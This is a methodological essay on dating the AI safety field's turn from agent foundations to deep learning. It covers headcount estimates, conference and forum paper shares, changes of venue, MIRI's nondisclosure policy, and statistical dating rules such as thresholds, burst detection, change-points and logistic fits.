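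Even a complete series of job advertisements would under-represent theory, because theorists often work independently on grants or join a group through a workshop or a personal contact, and neither route produces an advertisement. A few large companies also post a great many engineering jobs. Labour economists use commercial databases of millions of online vacancies to study demand for AI skills, and these could show how much of any rise in machine learning requirements was common to all research jobs. But AI safety is such a small field that its postings would be hard to find in a general database without a list of employers.

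### Counting the people in the field

The best-known estimates of the field's size over time come from Stephen McAleese, who counts full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). In 2022 he estimated that about 300 worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as governance. His *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put the numbers at about 600 and 500.

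He lists the organisations, estimates the staff at each and adds them up. He found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites, staff profiles and publications. He describes the final figure for each as an intuitive guess. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 staff. The estimates can be too low or too high. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley is listed with 10 staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. A researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also leaves out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

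The figures for past years are much less reliable than the current ones, because *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 people on the list, so it adds 30 people to every year since. That is more than half of the estimate of about 50 for 2015. A reader who was in the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people in total, and McAleese agreed that his own estimate was too high. In 2022 he had assumed that organisations grow steadily from their founding, which would give DeepMind about 11 people in 2015.

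The choice also affects the growth rate. The 2025 analysis fits annual growth of 21% in technical staff, while an increase from 300 to 600 in three years is about 26% a year. Neither figure is reliable, because the second list includes organisations that the first one missed. Another reader pointed out that the estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 in the old analysis to over 100 in the new one. He suggested that the present total might also be 50–100% too low, since each revision adds people who had already been working on the subject for years.

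Each organisation also has a single research category throughout its life, which strongly affects the running question. On the 2025 list, agent foundations had 10 of the 56 technical staff in 2015, or 18%. If DeepMind had 11 people instead of 30, the share would be 27%. MIRI is listed under agent foundations from 2000 until its technical work ends in 2024, so its machine learning agenda doesn't show up in the data. When MIRI drops out, the number of people in agent foundations falls from 18 to 8 in a single step. That drop marks the end of one organisation's technical research, years after most of the field had turned to deep learning.

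Founding years are more reliable than staff numbers because they are usually on public record. Six of the ten interpretability groups on the list were founded in 2024, which is decent evidence of a burst of new organisations that year. Lists like this miss groups that closed early and left little trace, so they undercount groups from earlier years. Only three of the 70 entries have a closing year, and all three closed in 2024.

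## Correcting for field growth and changes of venue

Headcounts of AI safety researchers are rough, but the field is almost certainly many times larger than it was in 2015, so counts of posts and papers on almost any part of it have risen too. To date a change of focus, an analyst has to remove the effect of that growth and then work out how much of the remaining change came from newcomers. The work may also have moved from one website or conference to another without changing.

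### Growth in the count and growth in the share

The 2026 study that used a language model to sort papers from three machine learning conferences gives a total for every year, so readers can separate the two kinds of growth.

| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
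| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2025 the number of safety papers rose about 83-fold. The conferences accepted 4.5 times as many papers in total, and safety's share of them rose about 18-fold (4.5 × 18 is roughly 83). If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 41 safety papers in 2025.

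The 18-fold figure depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019 that the model classed as safety. If the model had put five more of that year's 2,701 papers in that class, the rise would have been about 12-fold. Measured from 2020, the rise is less than ninefold. It is safer to say that the share rose from under 1% to about 6%, which is true from either year.

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, yet it has almost as many accepted papers as all three conferences had in 2025. ICLR and ICML together accepted 7,105 papers in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), so these two conferences grew by about 69% in a year. Comparing 999 safety papers with 744 therefore understates the growth. Comparing the shares is fairer, provided that safety papers make up about the same share of accepted papers at NeurIPS as at the other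 two, as they have so far.

Their counts are also a check on the denominators. For the same three conferences, they agree with the table to within about 1% in every year except 2021, when the table has 303 more papers. Using the smaller total would only raise safety's 2021 share from 0.66% to 0.71%.

### Choosing the denominator

Dividing safety papers by all machine learning papers shows how much attention machine learning researchers give to safety. Finding when safety researchers turned to deep learning instead requires dividing by all safety work. Dividing by all the posts on a site shows what its readers see, which also depends on how much people write about other topics.

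The same subject can have different shares in different collections. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from a Georgetown University project that tracks trends in science and technology, puts safety at 2% of all AI research. At the three conferences, safety's share was 4.2% over the whole period. Both figures could be right, since the conferences are a small and unusual part of AI research and the definitions of safety probably differ.

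A subject's share can also fall while work on it grows. Natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, has its own conferences, run by or associated with the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) reports that their yearly output grew about ninefold between 2015 and 2025, while the number of NLP papers at general machine learning conferences grew about twentyfold. The NLP conferences' share of NLP papers across the two groups therefore fell during the fastest expansion in their history.

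In a growing field, a topic with a steady number of papers quickly loses share. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on neural machine translation at ACL's main annual conference peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022. The conference grew from 1,651 accepted papers in 2022 to 4,547 in 2025, so a topic with a flat count lost nearly two thirds of its share. A dating rule based on share would show a shift away from translation over those years, even though the number of translation papers hardly changed.

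The same thing may have happened to agent foundations. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* is a personal dataset of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, including publications, grants and the founding of organisations. Its "foundations and strategy" category covers agent foundations, value learning, forecasting and broad thinking about global risks. The category's share of events falls from 67% in 2005–13 to 6% in 2024–26. However, the first period has only nine events and the last has 82 (without grants), so the category's count fell only from about six to about five. Because the first period lasted nine years and the last two and a half, the category's yearly number of events roughly tripled.

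This is weak evidence about how much theory people were doing. The compiler warns that the counts reflect how thorough the collection was, and that recent years are covered in much more detail. But it shows why a claim that agent foundations declined should specify whether it means share of the field or amount of work. The share almost certainly fell, but the amount may not have.

A subject can also spread so widely that it no longer belongs to the field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and alignment researchers did much to develop it. An arXiv search in the same dataset finds 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The compiler attributes this growth to RLHF ceasing to be a safety topic and becoming standard practice in machine learning. Counting all 1,777 as alignment research would make the turn to deep learning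 look enormous, although many of those researchers were probably just using a popular training method. One solution is to count a paper only if its abstract gives a safety reason for the work, and to apply that rule to every year.

### Newcomers and changed minds

Once the analyst has a reliable share, the next step is to find out whose work changed it. Suppose the established authors on a forum write 100 posts a year. The table shows what happens when some of them change subject and newcomers arrive.

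| | Deep learning posts before | Deep learning posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Established authors | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Newcomers | none | 80 of 100 |
| Everyone | 20 of 100 (20%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

The share rises by 35 percentage points. Without the newcomers it would have risen from 20% to 30%, so 10 points come from changed minds and the other 25 from arrivals. In general, if newcomers write a fraction *w* of the later posts,

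change in share = (established after − established before) + *w* × (newcomers − established after)

In the example this is 10 + 0.5 × 50. This calculation attributes the full 10 points to established authors changing their minds, as if newcomers had joined a forum that had already changed. Alternatively, because established authors write only half of the later posts, their 10-point change moves the total by 5, and newcomers account for the other 30. Both versions add up to 35 and neither is more correct, so an analyst should report both. Here, newcomers account for most of the shift in both versions.

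Departures can also change the share. If theorists who wrote 25 of the original 100 posts left and everyone else posted as before, deep learning would rise from 20 of 100 posts to 20 of 75, or 27%. So it is best to compare established authors who posted in both periods, and to separately count those who left.

"Newcomer" also needs a definition. Everyone looks like a newcomer in the first year of any record. A machine learning professor with twenty years of publications looks like one when she first posts on the Alignment Forum, but she has changed subject rather than started a career. Requiring two or three years of earlier activity across all the venues before counting someone as established, and leaving out the first years of the series, removes the worst of these errors.

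The conference study has some evidence about arrivals. Its researchers searched the safety papers for affiliations with a list of safety organisations and programmes, and for acknowledgements of funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The tracked organisations and funders supported far more papers in 2026, but about 85% of the increase came from elsewhere. The true share may be a little lower, because the researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and a fixed list can easily miss new organisations.

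ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* is consistent with this. In its data, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety-related articles, and all three are large producers of AI research in general. But neither source shows how many of the outsiders were new researchers and how many were established ones who had taken up safety.

Stephen McAleese estimates that at most about 50 people worked on technical AI safety in 2015, and about 600 did in 2025. Even if all 50 had been theorists who switched to deep learning, they would make up only about 8% of the 2025 total. Most of the field's shift since 2015 must therefore come from people who joined later. This doesn't apply to the first few years, when the field was small enough that a dozen people changing subject could noticeably change the share working on deep learning.

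Researchers have studied both groups in NLP, a larger field. According to *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), the number of first-time authors in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, has been growing exponentially since the mid-2010s. Yet *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) found that the average author was more experienced than in much of the field's history. Both can be true because the number of returning authors can grow too. If a field goes from 100 new authors and 200 returning ones to 1,000 and 2,000, it has ten times as many newcomers, but they are still a third of the total. A surge in first-time authors therefore doesn't by itself show that they caused a shift.

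Jurgens followed 4,181 established NLP authors and found that the share of their papers at general machine learning conferences was 8.6 percentage points higher in 2021–26 than in 2015–20. The change was about the same for junior and veteran researchers. Among newer authors, the proportion who published mostly at those conferences rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but established researchers and newcomers moved in the same direction at the same time. This is evidence against the idea that a field changes only when a new generation replaces the old one, at least for a change like submitting to a different conference, which is easier than changing research subject.

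### When the work moves to another site

Jurgens also split the movement into a part due to changing topics and a larger part due to changing habits about where to submit. An analyst who used each conference as a stand-in for a topic would have mistaken much of the movement for a change in what people study.

The table shows the same error with invented numbers. Researchers produce 50 pieces of theory and 50 of deep learning every year, but in Year 2 some deep learning researchers start posting on a forum instead of arXiv.

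| | Forum, Year 1 | arXiv, Year 1 | Forum, Year 2 | arXiv, Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Deep learning | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Deep learning's share | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The forum data show a strong shift toward deep learning and the arXiv data show an equally strong shift away from it, even though nobody has changed subject.

Discussion of agent foundations has moved between sites several times. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting material for LessWrong in February 2009 (*History of Less Wrong*). In March 2015 MIRI opened a separate forum for the problems in its technical agenda (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Many of the forum's early users had written about these subjects on LessWrong or belonged to a closed email group on decision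 theory (*Welcome New Contributors*).

*A Brief History of LessWrong* describes a steady decline in activity on the site in 2015 and 2016, which ended after a new team relaunched it in 2017. During the decline, readers would have seen less agent foundations work on LessWrong, partly because the whole site was less active and partly because some of the theorists had a new forum of their own. Those readers could easily have concluded that people were losing interest in the subject.

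The Alignment Forum replaced MIRI's forum in 2018. The EA Forum's page on the *AI Alignment Forum* dates the test version to 10 July and the official launch to 29 October. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, wrote that his team had worked with MIRI to import everything from the old site and redirect its links. Since Alignment Forum posts are also LessWrong posts, the imports should fill much of the gap in a recent copy of LessWrong. A copy from before the import would give lower counts for the same years.

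The new forum also had a broader scope. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* called agent foundations one particular paradigm and said that, as the AI landscape had shifted, researchers in other paradigms needed to talk to one another too. If the two forums are joined into a single series, the share of agent foundations will therefore fall in 2018 partly because the organisers invited other researchers. But their reason for inviting them is some evidence that the field was already changing by the middle of that year.

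Monthly counts for 2018 also reflect the organisers' schedules. On the day of the test launch, participants in a MIRI summer programme all posted write-ups of their ideas, and a reader asked why there were suddenly so many posts. From the official launch, the team planned to release about one post a day from three introductory series, starting with *Embedded Agency*, which was about agent foundations. Yearly totals, or counts of authors instead of posts, are less sensitive to such bursts.

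The imports also affect Kirchner and colleagues' data, in which rapid growth starts in 2017, a year before the Alignment Forum opened. Any forum posts in the data from before the opening must have come from MIRI's forum or from LessWrong posts that someone chose to include. MIRI built its forum for agent foundations, so the early data would lean towards foundations work even if people were discussing other kinds of alignment elsewhere. This probably exaggerates how dominant foundations work was in those years, though MIRI's 2014 agenda is independent evidence that the subject was important then.

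Old work can also reappear with a new date. Arbital, an attempted successor to Wikipedia, shut down as a project in 2017 and left a substantial amount of writing about alignment. LessWrong moved the public pages to its own site in February 2025 (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). Most became wiki pages, which a count of posts would miss. The team also published *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* as a post, which a date-based series would count as 2025 work although the articles were written in about 2015–17.

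### Pooling venues, following authors and comparing overlaps

The most direct way to correct for changes of venue is to combine all the venues and count each piece of work once, at its earliest date. Jurgens pooled six sources of paper records and removed duplicates by comparing titles, years and identifiers. In AI safety, the same idea may appear as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper, and Kirchner and colleagues note that people often cross-post or announce reports on the Alignment Forum. Matching titles isn't enough, because titles can change between versions. The conference study could not retrieve the text of 45 safety papers accepted at ICML in 2026 because their titles had changed so much between the first and final versions. Comparing authors and abstracts as well would catch many duplicates whose titles had changed.

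Pooling is especially useful when organisers create a new outlet. In 2020 the NLP conferences began to publish Findings, a collection for papers that reviewers thought worth publishing but did not select for the main programme. Between Jurgens's two periods, established authors' share fell by 19.2 points at the main conferences and rose by 14.8 points in Findings. Across all NLP venues, including workshops and journals, it fell by only about 9 points. Counting only the main conferences would have more than doubled the apparent decline.

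The pooled series still needs a consistent way to decide which papers belong to the field. Jurgens used a language model to identify the papers about NLP and hid the venue so that it could not influence the result. But when he checked a sample by hand, 94% of the papers the model accepted from NLP venues were about NLP, compared with 79% from general machine learning conferences. Most of the errors were papers on general methods that researchers had happened to apply to a language model. If such papers became more common after 2020, some of the migration he measured is a classification error.

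Following a fixed panel of authors removes the effect of newcomers and shows where people moved. Jurgens began with 320,775 authors and narrowed them to 5,403 who had written at least three NLP papers by the end of 2020, with NLP making up at least half of their work. He then dropped the 1,222 who published nothing on NLP after 2020. This makes sense for a study of where active NLP researchers publish, but it would be a serious mistake in a study of researchers changing subjects, because it would remove the people who had changed. An analyst dating the shift away from agent foundations could take everyone who posted on MIRI's forum between 2015 and 2018 and look for their later work at every venue, keeping those who disappear in a separate category.

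The remaining option is to compare venues during the years when both were running. Suppose that deep learning makes up 8% of posts on an old forum in Year 1 and 10% in Year 3. A new forum opens in Year 3 with a share of 30%, which reaches 45% by Year 5. Joining the two series gives a rise of 37 points, but 20 of those are the gap between the forums in Year 3, so the rise within the forums was 17 points.

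This correction assumes a constant gap between the forums, which is doubtful when authors choose between them by subject. MIRI's forum and the Alignment Forum also overlapped for only a few months, including the unusual days around the two launches. LessWrong is a better basis for a long series because it ran throughout and later received the posts from both. The analyst should still mark the 2015 and 2018 changes on the graph and check whether the onset falls close to either.

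### Work that nobody published

None of these corrections can recover work that researchers kept private. On 22 November 2018, less than four weeks after the Alignment Forum's official launch, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

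Its executive director, Nate Soares, gave several reasons. He thought a better theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and that it would be hard to tell in advance which ideas would. Researchers had reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider this risk before having an idea. He also doubted that half-finished work would help outsiders much, and wanted his staff to spend their time on research instead of explaining it.

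MIRI was the best-known centre of agent foundations, so a drop in its publishing could make a shift to deep learning look larger or earlier than it was. Suppose a field produces 40 pieces of theory and 60 of deep learning a year. If the theorists stop publishing half their work, theory falls from 40% of the published total to 25% (20 of 80), even though nobody has changed what they work on.

The analyst can't count the missing work but can test how much it matters by comparing two series. One uses only published work, and the other assumes that MIRI kept producing theory at its average rate from before the policy. If both give the same onset, the policy made little difference to the date. If they don't, it is more honest to report a range. The second series probably overstates MIRI's theory output, because some of its unpublished research was engineering work on newer projects.

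Companies also withhold work. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) points out that OpenAI said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. If AI companies withheld more of their research as they grew, counts of public papers would understate deep learning in the later years. The two omissions bias the counts in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

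### Text written with AI

Language models have also made it easier to write papers and posts, and arXiv gave this as a reason for restricting review and position papers in 2025. It is hard to say how much this has added to counts of AI safety work. At the three machine learning conferences, accepted papers grew by about 23% a year from 2019 to 2022 and by about 35% a year from 2022 to 2025. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 could explain the faster growth, but so could the surge of money and people into AI after that.

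Peer review doesn't necessarily keep the extra papers out. The conference study found that acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% while the conferences grew. At a 25% acceptance rate, a conference with 10,000 submissions publishes 2,500 papers. If AI tools add another 4,000 submissions and the rate stays the same, it publishes 3,500, even if reviewers reject most of the machine-written papers and accept more of the others.

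AI writing tools would only distort a subject's share of posts if people used them more for some kinds of work than for others. Suppose a forum has 100 posts on theory and 100 on experiments. AI assistance increases theory posts by half, because they need only text, and experimental posts by a tenth, because someone still has to run the experiments. Theory's share then rises from 50% to 58%, which would hide part of a turn to experimental work such as deep learning. The effect could go the other way if language models save experimenters more time by writing their code.

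Following a fixed panel of authors helps here too. If the same people publish much more after 2022 on every subject, the analyst can attribute some of the growth in the count to faster writing. Counting distinct authors instead of posts limits the effect further, though it does not help with new accounts created only to publish generated text. Software meant to detect such text needs the same yearly hand check as any other classifier, because its error rates can change whenever a new model comes out.

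## Turning a yearly series into a date

A corrected series gives a share for each year, and the analyst needs a rule to turn those shares into a single date. Reasonable rules can give dates several years apart from the same shares. The conference study's safety papers are a good test case because the study gives the total number of accepted papers for each year, although its 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS. The study's figures measure safety's share of machine learning research, so the dates below don't mark the turn from agent foundations to deep learning, but a series for that turn would raise the same problems.

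| Year | Safety's share | Multiple of the previous year's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.33% | |
| 2020 | 0.71% | 2.1 |
| 2021 | 0.66% | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 0.96% | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 1.53% | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 4.15% | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 6.07% | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 8.34% | 1.4 |

### Threshold, largest-rise and half-level rules

A threshold rule puts the onset in the first year when the share passes a fixed level. With a level of 1%, that is 2023. The 2022 share was 0.96%, which rounds to 1.0%, and two more safety papers among that year's 4,998 would have moved the onset to 2022. Changing the level moves the onset further, to 2020 at 0.5% and to 2025 at 5%. A threshold is most convincing when the level has a meaning outside the series, such as the usual share of an established subject. Because a focus shift is a lasting change, the rule should also require the share to stay above the level for a few years.

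A largest-rise rule picks the year with the biggest proportional increase, which is 2024, when the share grew 2.7-fold. The runner-up is 2020, when the share grew 2.1-fold from only nine papers. If the study had found seven safety papers in 2019 instead of nine, the rule would have narrowly picked 2020. Measuring the rise in percentage points avoids this problem and also gives 2024, though it tends to favour late years in a growing series. Either way, the rule finds the steepest part of the rise, which can come well after the onset. Safety's share had already more than quadrupled by 2023.

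A half-level rule picks the first year when the share reaches half its latest value. The latest share is 8.34%, so the threshold is 4.17%. The 2024 share is 4.15%, so the date is 2025. Rounding the shares to one decimal place changes the date to 2024, because half of 8.3% is 4.15% and the 2024 share becomes 4.2%. Rules like this should therefore use the original counts.

The half-level date also changes as the series gets longer, because each new year replaces the value that the rule halves.

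| Last year in the series | Half the latest share | Date by the half-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.48% | 2020 |
| 2023 | 0.76% | 2022 |
| 2024 | 2.08% | 2024 |
| 2025 | 3.04% | 2024 |
| 2026 | 4.17% | 2025 |

If the share passes about 12.1% in 2027, the date will move to 2026. An analyst who used this rule every year would keep concluding that the shift had just happened. The rule works well only when the share has levelled off.

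### Burst detection

*Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) presents a method for finding periods when a topic is unusually common. Kleinberg started with his own email, then adapted the method to conference papers, which arrive in batches. The simplest version assumes that each batch, here a year, is in either a normal or a raised state, and finds the sequence of states that explains the counts with the lowest total penalty.

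The normal rate, *p*₀, is the subject's share of all papers in the whole series. For safety it is 2,328 / 55,794, or 4.17%. The raised rate is *s* × *p*₀, where the analyst chooses *s*. With *s* = 2 it is 8.34%. If a year has *d* papers, of which *r* are on the subject, the cost of placing it in a state with rate *p* is

cost = −ln [ C(*d*, *r*) × *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^(*d* − *r*) ]

where C(*d*, *r*) is the number of ways of choosing *r* papers from *d*. The expression in brackets is the binomial probability of finding exactly *r* papers on the subject, so a year costs little in a state whose rate fits it well. Switching from the normal state to the raised one costs an extra γ ln *n*, where *n* is the number of years and γ is usually 1. Switching back down is free.

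C(*d*, *r*) is the same in both states, so it cancels when we compare them. The amount saved by putting a year in the raised state is

saving = *r* ln *s* − (*d* − *r*) ln [ (1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *s* *p*₀) ]

| Year | Saving with *s* = 2 | Saving with *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −220.2 | −482.9 |
| 2024 | −123.5 | −371.1 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | −230.9 |
| 2026 | 203.6 | 97.1 |

The savings for earlier years are all negative too. With eight years in the series, the penalty for switching up to the burst state is ln 8, or about 2.1. With *s* = 2, the net saving is 3.5 + 203.6 − 2.1 = 205.0 if the burst starts in 2025 and 203.6 − 2.1 = 201.5 if it starts in 2026, so the burst starts in 2025. With *s* = 3, only 2026 has a positive saving, so the burst starts in 2026.

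In a long series with thousands of papers a year, this is close to a threshold rule. With *s* = 2, a year enters the raised state if its share is above about 6.03%, and the 2025 share is 6.07%. With 736 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744, the start would have moved to 2026. With *s* = 3, the threshold is about 7.66%.

The method can't date this burst to 2024 for any *s* above 1, because the share that year was slightly below the "normal" rate of 4.17%. The normal rate is high because it includes the burst itself, and the last two years contain 43% of all the papers. If we instead use the rate for 2019–22, 0.71%, and keep *s* = 2, the burst starts in 2023. This baseline departs from Kleinberg's definition but seems more sensible for a subject that has grown almost continuously.

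Kleinberg's version suits subjects that rise and fall. In the titles of papers at two database conferences from 1975 to 2001, it finds a burst of "object-oriented" from 1987 to 1994, and bursts of "web" from 1998 and "xml" from 1999 that were still going when the data ended. Each conference published only a few dozen papers, so a word's frequency varied widely from one conference to the next. The penalty for switching prevents each jump from becoming a separate burst. In the safety series, the penalty is tiny compared with the improvement in fit, so it has no effect on the date.

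A burst in a word doesn't always reflect growing interest in a subject. "Data" and "base" both burst in the late 1970s, largely because many authors wrote "database" as two words. The choice of *s* also depends on the kind of change the analyst wants to find, since larger values yield briefer, more intense bursts. Kleinberg used 2 for paper titles, but values of 8 and 16 worked better for finding events lasting five to ten years in two centuries of presidential addresses.

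Software for the method exists, but its results are worth checking by hand. The Python package *burst detection*, on PyPI, includes a worked example of ten periods in which the first burst starts in the fifth. By Kleinberg's definition it should start in the fourth, because that period fits the raised rate better than the base rate. Including it lowers the total that the method minimizes by about 1.3 and doesn't add another switch between rates. In a yearly series, an error like this would make the date a year late.

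### Change-point models

A change-point model assumes that a series follows one pattern before a break and another after it. In the simplest version, each pattern is a constant level. The analyst tries every possible break, calculates the average share on each side, adds up the squared distances of the yearly shares from their averages, and picks the break with the smallest total. For the safety series, the total is 63.3 with no break, 25.3 if the new level starts in 2023, 9.6 in 2024, 12.5 in 2025 and 28.8 in 2026. The date is therefore 2024, though 2025 fits nearly as well.

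This model fits a break even to a series that has none. If a share rises steadily from 1% to 8% over eight years, the best break is in the middle and removes 76% of the squared error, although the share rose no faster that year than in any other.

A joinpoint model, common in cancer statistics, is better for gradual growth. It fits straight lines that meet at the break, so the growth rate changes there. For the safety shares, the best-fitting break is 2023. The share grows by about 0.3 percentage points a year before then and about 2.3 afterwards.

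The result depends on the scale, however. *Joinpoint* (Chen, Feuer and colleagues) usually fits segments that are straight on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means constant percentage growth. On that scale, a single line growing about 60% a year accounts for 96% of the variation in the safety shares. The best bend moves to 2022 and removes only about two fifths of the remaining error, which is too little to establish a bend with eight points. The analyst should decide in advance whether a shift means faster growth in percentage points or faster proportional growth.

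Adding breaks always improves the fit, so their number has to be limited. The joinpoint software starts with the minimum number of breaks and adds more only if a permutation test shows they are statistically significant, according to *Joinpoint trend analysis software*, a page from the US public health agency CDC. In its reports on cancer trends, the National Cancer Institute allows at most one break in a series of 7 to 11 points and at most two in a series of 12 to 16. The safety series could therefore have one. A yearly series on AI alignment from 2014 to 2026 would have 13 points and could have two.

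Binary segmentation is one way to find several breaks. As *Changepoint Analysis of Topic Proportions in Temporal Text Data* (2021) explains, the analyst finds the best single break in the series and keeps it if the evidence exceeds a threshold. The analyst then repeats the search separately on the data before and after the break, until no part has a break that passes the threshold. Because the method never revisits earlier breaks, the final combination can be poor. Bai and Perron (2003) describe an efficient algorithm that finds the best combination for any given number of breaks. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) presents another exact method, PELT, and reports that it is substantially more accurate than binary segmentation. Binary segmentation is faster, but the difference hardly matters for a series of a few hundred points or fewer.

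Milošević and Perovic (2026), in *Change-point analysis of textual data*, applied binary segmentation to 68,542 abstracts from arXiv's stat.ML category, grouped by month from May 2007. They found breaks in October 2016, February 2018, November 2020 and December 2022, and linked them to the expansion of deep learning, the rise of data science, large pretrained models such as GPT-3, and the release of ChatGPT. They caution that these links aren't evidence of causation. Their test tracked only three words, "topic", "cluster" and "learn", whose frequency could change for many reasons, and in a field this busy almost any month is close to some important event.

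Their results also show how easily a date can be off by one period. The first segment ends in October 2016, so the new pattern begins in November. In yearly data, confusing the last year of the old pattern with the first year of the new one moves the date by a year.

Some shifts have no break at all. Medeiros, Quigley and Revie (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora*, studied 17,877 economics articles from 1970 to 2018 and describe the spread of a new idea as a sustained reallocation of attention. Their method can miss a new idea that is expressed in existing vocabulary. It found separate topics for field experiments in development economics and for research on gender and wages, but not for Paul Romer's theory of growth, which used the established language of macroeconomics. A turn to deep learning among theorists who kept their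 old vocabulary could be equally hard to detect.

### Logistic curves

A logistic curve describes a share that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

share = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*L* is the level at which the share settles, *k* is the speed of the rise and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when the share reaches *L*/2. The share takes 4.39/*k* years to rise from a tenth of *L* to nine tenths. The midpoint refines the half-level date by using data from every year and by estimating the final level from the curve instead of taking the latest value.

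Early data barely constrain *L*, the curve's ceiling. The safety share hasn't levelled off, so an analyst has to guess where it will. Fitting the curve with three different ceilings gives three different midpoints.

| Assumed ceiling | Midpoint |
|---|---|
| 10% | Between 2024 and 2025 |
| 20% | About 2027 |
| 50% | About 2029 |

Two of these dates are in the future. A logistic curve suits a shift that is clearly over, such as one method replacing another. The onset can then be defined as the time when the share reached a tenth of its final level. For a share that is still climbing, a threshold or a joinpoint model is safer.

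### How certain the date is

The number of papers on a subject varies by chance even if interest in it doesn't change. For a subject with a small share of papers, 95% of this variation falls within about 1.96 times the square root of the count. The conference study found 31 safety papers in 2021, so the margin is about 11 papers in either direction. The same level of interest could easily have produced 20 papers (0.4% of the total) or 42 (0.9%).

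A bootstrap shows how much this matters for the date. For each year, a program draws papers at random from that year's papers, allowing repeats, until it has as many as that year originally had. It applies the dating rule to the new series, then repeats the process, usually a thousand times or more. The table shows roughly how often each date would come up for the safety series.

| Rule | Dates across the redrawn series |
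|---|---|
| First year above 1% | 2023 in 58%, 2022 in 39%, earlier in 3% |
| Largest proportional rise | 2024 in about 70%, 2020 in nearly all the rest |
| First year at half the latest share | 2025 in 52%, 2024 in 48% |

The threshold date is best reported as "2022 or 2023", since those years cover 97% of the results. The half-level date is split almost evenly between two years. The largest-rise rule has the widest spread because it depends on the nine papers from 2019.

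Resampling papers one at a time assumes that they are independent. But a team that gets interested in a subject may write five papers on it, and then the bootstrap underestimates the uncertainty. Redrawing teams or authors instead of papers allows for this. Milošević and Perovic had the same problem with words, since an abstract that uses "cluster" once is likely to use it again. All nine breaks they tested were significant at the 5% level when they assumed that words were independent, but only four were when they resampled whole abstracts. One of the other five, in November 2011, had a p-value of 0.054.

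Growth in the number of papers can produce false breaks too. Milošević and Perovic simulated 100 months of abstracts in which word use never changed but the number of abstracts doubled about every two years. An older type of test, which gives a month with a handful of abstracts the same weight as one with a hundred, found a break in 13.5% of the simulations instead of the intended 5%. A version that accounted for the number of words in each month stayed close to 5%. AI research has grown quickly for years, so an analyst should weight each period by its size.

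Shuffling the data can test whether there is any shift to date. Kleinberg kept the arrival times of his emails but randomly reassigned the messages to them. The total weight of the bursts, which measures how much better the raised states fit, was 369,980 in the real archive and averaged 25,141 across 100 shuffled versions. An analyst can do the same with papers by shuffling them between years while keeping the number of papers in each year fixed.

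Bai and Perron discuss how to calculate statistical intervals for break dates as well, but the calculation is delicate. Zeileis and Kleiber, in *Validating multiple structural change models*, repeated Bai and Perron's analysis and confirmed most of the findings but could not reproduce some of the intervals, apparently because of numerical problems in the software.

None of these methods accounts for classification errors. If the language model missed a fifth of the safety papers every year, the true share for 2022 would be 1.2%, and the threshold date would move from 2023 to 2022. The analyst should therefore recalculate the date with the highest and lowest plausible error rates and report the full range of dates.

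### Yearly or monthly bins

Monthly bins allow a more precise date than yearly ones, but chance affects them more. Suppose the 4,674 papers of 2021, including the 31 on safety, had arrived evenly through the year. Each month would average about 390 papers, 2.6 of them on safety. Chance alone would push safety's share above 1% in about 26% of months, so the year would have a 97% chance of at least one such month. A rule that picks the first month above 1% would therefore almost certainly date the onset to 2021 or earlier, although the share for the whole year was only 0.66%. Requiring three consecutive months above 1% would cut the chance of a false onset that year to about 13%.

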